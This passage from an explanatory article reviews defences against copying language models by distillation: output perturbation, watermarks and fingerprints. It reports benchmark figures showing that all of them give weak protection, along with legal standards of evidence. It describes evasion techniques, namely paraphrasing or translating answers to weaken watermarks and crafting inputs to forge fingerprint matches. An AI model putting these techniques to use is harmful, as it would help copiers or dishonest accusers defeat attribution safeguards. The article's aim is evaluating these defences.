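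Three more defences are meant to make the target's answers less useful for training a copy: antidistillation sampling, DOGe (which retrains the target's output layer) and Trace Rewriting (which rewrites each answer before the customer sees it). The next table shows the copies' average accuracy on six standard tests.

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
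| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |

Antidistillation sampling produced the largest reduction, 3.5 percentage points against QEDKS, but it slightly improved the copy made by SODA. Only Trace Rewriting lowered accuracy against all three attacks, each time by less than one point. The differences are so small that even this consistent result could be chance.

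The watermarks did no better. ADFP left no usable signal in any copy. GINSEW's signal was extremely weak throughout, and in SODA's copy it was weaker after training on watermarked answers than after training on ordinary ones.

The results for the third watermark, Radioactivity, are more worrying. A copy that QEDKS had trained on answers without the watermark got a p-value of about 1 in 38 million, almost the same as the corresponding copy trained on watermarked answers. An owner who relied on that figure would be almost certain, wrongly, that the first copy had learned from watermarked text. A p-value is reliable only if the test's assumptions about ordinary text hold, and repeated phrases, for example, can violate them. With SODA, the copy trained on ordinary answers had a p-value of 0.03, which many researchers would count as significant, while the copy trained on watermarked answers had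 0.18.

The last defence, DuFFin, compares a suspect's answers to 508 multiple-choice questions with the target's. The three copies agreed with the target on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions. Four models that Liu and colleagues hadn't copied from it agreed on 28%, 36%, 55% and 71%. A randomly chosen copy would score higher than a randomly chosen model from these four only 17% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The two highest-scoring models of the four were also Qwen models, so DuFFin may have detected similarities between models from the same developer.

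None of the ten defences in the benchmark gave strong protection across the attacks. Some might still work elsewhere, since the benchmark used one pair of models and only 1,000 queries, and a watermark may need more text to leave a clear trace. It also didn't include LADS or Khilar's group monitors.

In separate tests with Llama models, the researchers used software to paraphrase watermarked answers, or translate them into French and back, before training the copy. This weakened the Radioactivity signal, but the copies also got worse. Translation lowered their accuracy by 5 to 11 points. A copier who tries to remove a watermark may therefore end up with a worse model.

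### What would convince a court?

A similar style or a high fingerprint score would be weak evidence in a lawsuit. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents a fingerprint for language models, warns that similar responses don't by themselves prove copying. The risk of wrongly inferring copying is greater if the investigator didn't compare the suspect model with the one it really came from.

The paper recommends three safeguards before anyone acts on a match: supporting documents or evidence from the model's parameters, a measured error rate, and a way for the accused to contest the result. Parameters are less useful in a distillation case because the copy has its own, so documents and account records matter more. The error rate should come from honest models similar to the suspect, including some from the same developer. The number of models the company has tested also matters, because checking 200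 honest models with a test that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce two false matches on average.

A dishonest owner could fake a match. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on an existing fingerprint in which specially chosen inputs raised the similarity between two unrelated models from 28% to 95%. A court therefore shouldn't let the accuser choose the test inputs after seeing the suspect's model. *iSeal* (2025) proposes a procedure in which the judge assigns the inputs.

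*iSeal* also has the owner plant a secret in the model during training. Only the original developer would know this secret, whereas anyone with the model's weights could claim a natural fingerprint as their own. The secret is useful against somebody who has stolen the weights, but a copy trained on the model's answers won't necessarily inherit it.

Even a genuine watermark wouldn't show how the rival got the text. Customers post chatbot answers on the web, and the rival may have collected them there or learned from another company's open model trained on them. To rule out these possibilities, the company would also need evidence connecting the rival to particular accounts, such as the request metadata behind Anthropic's accusations.
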